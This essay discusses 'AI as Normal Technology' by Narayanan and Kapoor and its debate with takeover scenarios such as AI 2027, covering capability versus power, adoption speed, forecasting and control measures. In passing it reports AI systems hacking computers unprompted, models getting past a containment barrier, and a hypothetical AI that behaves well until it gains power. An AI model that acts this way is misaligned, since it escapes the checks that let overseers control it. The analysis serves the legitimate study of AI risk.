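Gradual disempowerment requires institutions to hand most of their work to AI, and Christiano's takeover requires an AI system that can turn its abilities into power before anyone stops it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why they expect neither in the foreseeable future.

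"AI as Normal Technology" uses "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously but took decades to do so and left people in charge. It presents this as the most typical outcome, without giving probabilities, and doesn't try to predict what would come after. It also leaves out military AI, partly because so much of it is secret. That is a large omission, since AI-enabled coups and most takeover stories involve control of weapons.

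### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a common way of arguing about superintelligence, which places animals, people and future AI on one scale of intelligence, with plenty of room above people. They think the comparison should be about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

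Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, gives another reason to distinguish the two. If intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. But his power depended on an army, a party and a police force that obeyed him, and no amount of intelligence would have replaced them.

On this view, people lose control only if a capable system first gains power and then uses it against them. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone could stop such a system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but would concentrate on stopping those capabilities from turning into power.

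The comparison is less reassuring for tasks where people add little. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that a chess player with a computer can hardly do better than follow its moves, but says few important tasks are like chess. Mathematics may be becoming one of them. In November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. People are doing a shrinking part of the work, although VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that they still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results.

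### How quickly AI spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how people work to use those products. Each stage causes delays. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and reorganise their workers.

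Progress is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars needed more than two decades of careful road testing. A tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tests had partly measured the doctor's own diagnosis.

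AI has since improved much faster than most people expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, underestimated progress the most. Only the leaders of AI companies generally overestimated it, by a small amount.

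| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| When AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
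| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

Forecasters' largest errors were about what AI can do. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that this is a poor guide to AI's effects, noting for example that passing the bar exam shows very little about the ability to practise law. Their prediction that economic change would be gradual has held up so far. But the revenue and work figures show that people also adopted AI somewhat faster than forecasters expected, and unrealistic tests cannot explain those errors.

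However, slow adoption gives little protection against hacking. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were discussing people who misuse AI, but the same is true of AI systems that break into computers without being told to, as some did that summer. AI companies can also use a new model for their own research straight away. Delays in the wider economy are good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, but much weaker evidence against a takeover that starts inside an AI company.

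### Prediction and persuasion

A system trying to take power would benefit from predicting what people will do and persuading them to help. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the best possible performance at both, because much of the remaining error is due to chance.

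Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. Forecasters often measure error by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A forecast of 60% will have an average error of 0.22, and a forecast of 70% will have an average of 0.21. Even a superintelligence could improve on the 60% forecast by only 0.01, unless it had information that made the result more certain. How far it could outperform human forecasters therefore depends on how much useful information people are missing, which nobody knows.

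AI forecasters have caught up quickly. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) changes his mind about a claim he made a year earlier, that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now works with an AI forecasting company, and reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on traditional questions. Researchers know less about how well it answers conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

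The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of its ten best bots with ten professional forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots trailed by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, a gap that chance could easily explain. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore survived so far, because the bots have at most matched the best people. The next few seasons will test it better. If the bots stop improving after matching the best people, that would suggest a limit close to human performance. If they clearly outperform them, people were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor thought.

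The prediction about persuasion in AI as Normal Technology is still untested. AI beat champion debaters in the trials described earlier, but the people being persuaded risked very little by changing their minds.

### Ordinary ways of keeping control

Narayanan and Kapoor reject both trusting an AI system to make its own safety decisions and having a person approve everything it does. A reviewer with too many decisions soon approves them without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer methods engineers already use elsewhere. A system gets access only to what it needs for its task, which security engineers call "least privilege". Monitors alert a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers stop the system when it crosses a set limit, and designers make its actions reversible where possible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision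 to make up a growing share of human work.

"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that unsafe AI will usually be bad for business. Cruise put driverless cars on the road more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, then lost its licence and fell behind. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would not be given more important work if it stole them. The paper acknowledges that social media turned out differently, because it is much harder to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm than a crash to a car. Damage to people's beliefs would also be hard to trace, so companies would have less reason to prevent it.

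Requiring AI systems to perform well on minor tasks first would catch a clumsy system but might miss one that behaved well only until it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They expect developers to detect it by examining models' internal workings and using other AI systems, with safeguards outside the model in case detection fails.

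The 2026 break-ins support part of this argument, since proper isolation would have prevented those Anthropic found in its own records. But OpenAI's models got past a barrier, and the companies were testing hacking skills, so they had good reason to be careful. Anthropic's employees also found the less aligned version of Mythos 5 more usable, so commercial pressure can favour the less safe model, at least until something goes wrong.

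### Common ground with AI 2027

In September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explained why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the takeover scenario *AI 2027*. Two months later, they published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo and two other *AI 2027* writers, titled *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

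The statement uses "strong AGI" for systems that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply. Both groups agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that things will not be normal at all if someone develops and deploys it within the next decade. Today's ordinary economic figures therefore fit both groups' expectations and do little to show which group is right. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay from May 2026, similarly argues that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies.

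The two groups expect strong AGI at very different times. In the statement, Kokotajlo and his two colleagues give median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it any time soon, and think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Being right about jobs would not rule out a takeover, since Carlsmith's argument requires AI to excel at only some tasks that bring power.

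Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo's group that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Neither group would let current AI control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. But Narayanan and Kapoor think methods other than alignment can provide much of the control needed later, while Kokotajlo's group expects those methods to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

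Some of the statement's shared predictions soon looked too cautious. One was that AI would not be able to work independently for long periods before strong AGI. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan used their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to examine Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916. They and their colleagues found that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google had not released the code or the records needed to check its claims. They still concluded that the experiment added to growing evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

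The statement also predicted that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. The mathematical results of 2026 may contradict this, depending on how much human direction "independently" allows. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) is tired of arguments like this. He recalls that twenty years ago, he and many of his colleagues said the time to panic would be when AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved famous problems in mathematics. He thinks that time has come, and objects to people who respond by asking for a new sign.

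Narayanan and Kapoor expected to be accused of moving the goalposts. They compare AI research to climbing a mountain with false summits, because people learn what a test failed to measure only after a machine has passed it. This argument is reasonable for tests of ability, but it could also excuse a view that no evidence would change. They avoid this problem by saying what would count against their view. In the Asterisk statement, they accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed or was no longer useful. They also write that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it repeatedly builds better versions of itself.

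### Resilience or restriction

Governments have to act before anyone knows which view is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The asteroid YR4 posed a similar kind of risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI catastrophe have much weaker foundations, because there are no similar past events or precise models to calculate from. They would fund more research and choose policies that help whichever view is right, such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening defences against attacks.

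In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, objects to giving speculative risks a low priority. The asteroid example supports this objection, because a 2% chance of impact would justify planning a defence while the measurements continued. Measuring an asteroid also doesn't make it more dangerous, whereas finding out how a much more capable AI would behave may require building it.

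Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which limits who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nuclear nonproliferation is partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no equivalent barrier, because the main techniques are widely known and public models are only months behind the best. Restrictions would therefore have to become steadily harsher to keep working.

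"AI as Normal Technology" also warns that restricting who can build advanced AI would concentrate power. If only a few companies could build it, most products would depend on their models, and a single flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only those companies' researchers would have the access needed for the deepest safety work. A single leaked model could defeat the restrictions and leave a society that had relied on them unprepared. Davidson and colleagues describe exclusive access to the best AI as one route to a coup.

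In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs but thinks AI's dangers may justify extraordinary measures, including stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the US government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released it, but later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. They add that tools for finding software flaws have been "superhuman" for years, were never banned, and became important to defenders.

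AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that the change will not be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and resilience requires the US government to do things it often does badly, such as coordinating agencies and paying for preparation in advance. The paper accepts some mild restrictions, including voluntary testing before release, if the extra time helps defenders prepare.

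Some policies that would help if one view of AI is right could be disastrous if the other is. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open models could spread power more widely if AI is a normal technology, but could otherwise release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A government could lift a ban on open models, but it might not want to give up its new powers. Choosing whether to allow open models therefore means judging which mistake would be harder to correct.

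### Who benefits from the existential framing

James O'Sullivan, in the magazine Noema in December 2025, and Bareis and Ackerl, in 2026, raised a different objection. They argued that describing AI as an existential risk serves the people who do so. For example, a company that warns its product might overpower humanity is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. It can also present itself as the responsible developer that governments should trust, and support rules that smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

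Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, make the broader criticism that writers with grand visions of AGI treat it as a kind of philosopher's stone that will remove the flaws of human institutions and leave only progress. Someone who believes that has little reason to ask who will own the technology or which institutions will have to change.

These criticisms may explain why some people make the claim, but they don't show that it is false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses an existential danger. Suppose also that a company that profits from fear would warn of the danger 90% of the time if it were real and 80% of the time if it were not. The warning should raise that person's estimate only to about 11%. The company's motive makes its warning very weak evidence, but it gives no reason to lower the estimate below 10%.

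Turing, Wiener and Good also made the claim long before today's AI companies existed, when they had no AI products to promote. Readers can check an argument such as Carlsmith's premise by premise, whoever makes it. Some people also have an interest in playing down the risk, since AI companies lose customers if people think their products are dangerous, and sceptics have reputations and books to protect. Motives matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word for the facts, as they often do with unreleased models. In those cases, independent access to the models and records would settle more than arguing about anyone's sincerity.

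Critics who worry more about people using AI than about AI itself are making a factual claim about which danger is greater. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations pursuing their own interests to cause the main harms, including mass surveillance, growing inequality, the decline of the free press and the erosion of trust. Grok's history supports this view, because its owner has already changed its answers several times, while no AI system has yet taken power. But past harms are a poor basis for comparing a continuing problem with a catastrophe that could happen only once.

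It is also unclear how much attention to one danger reduces attention to the other. Politicians have limited time, and a law aimed only at superintelligence would not help local newspapers. To address harms that AI is already causing, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism. Independent reporters would also be useful in a takeover, when people would need a source of news other than the AI.
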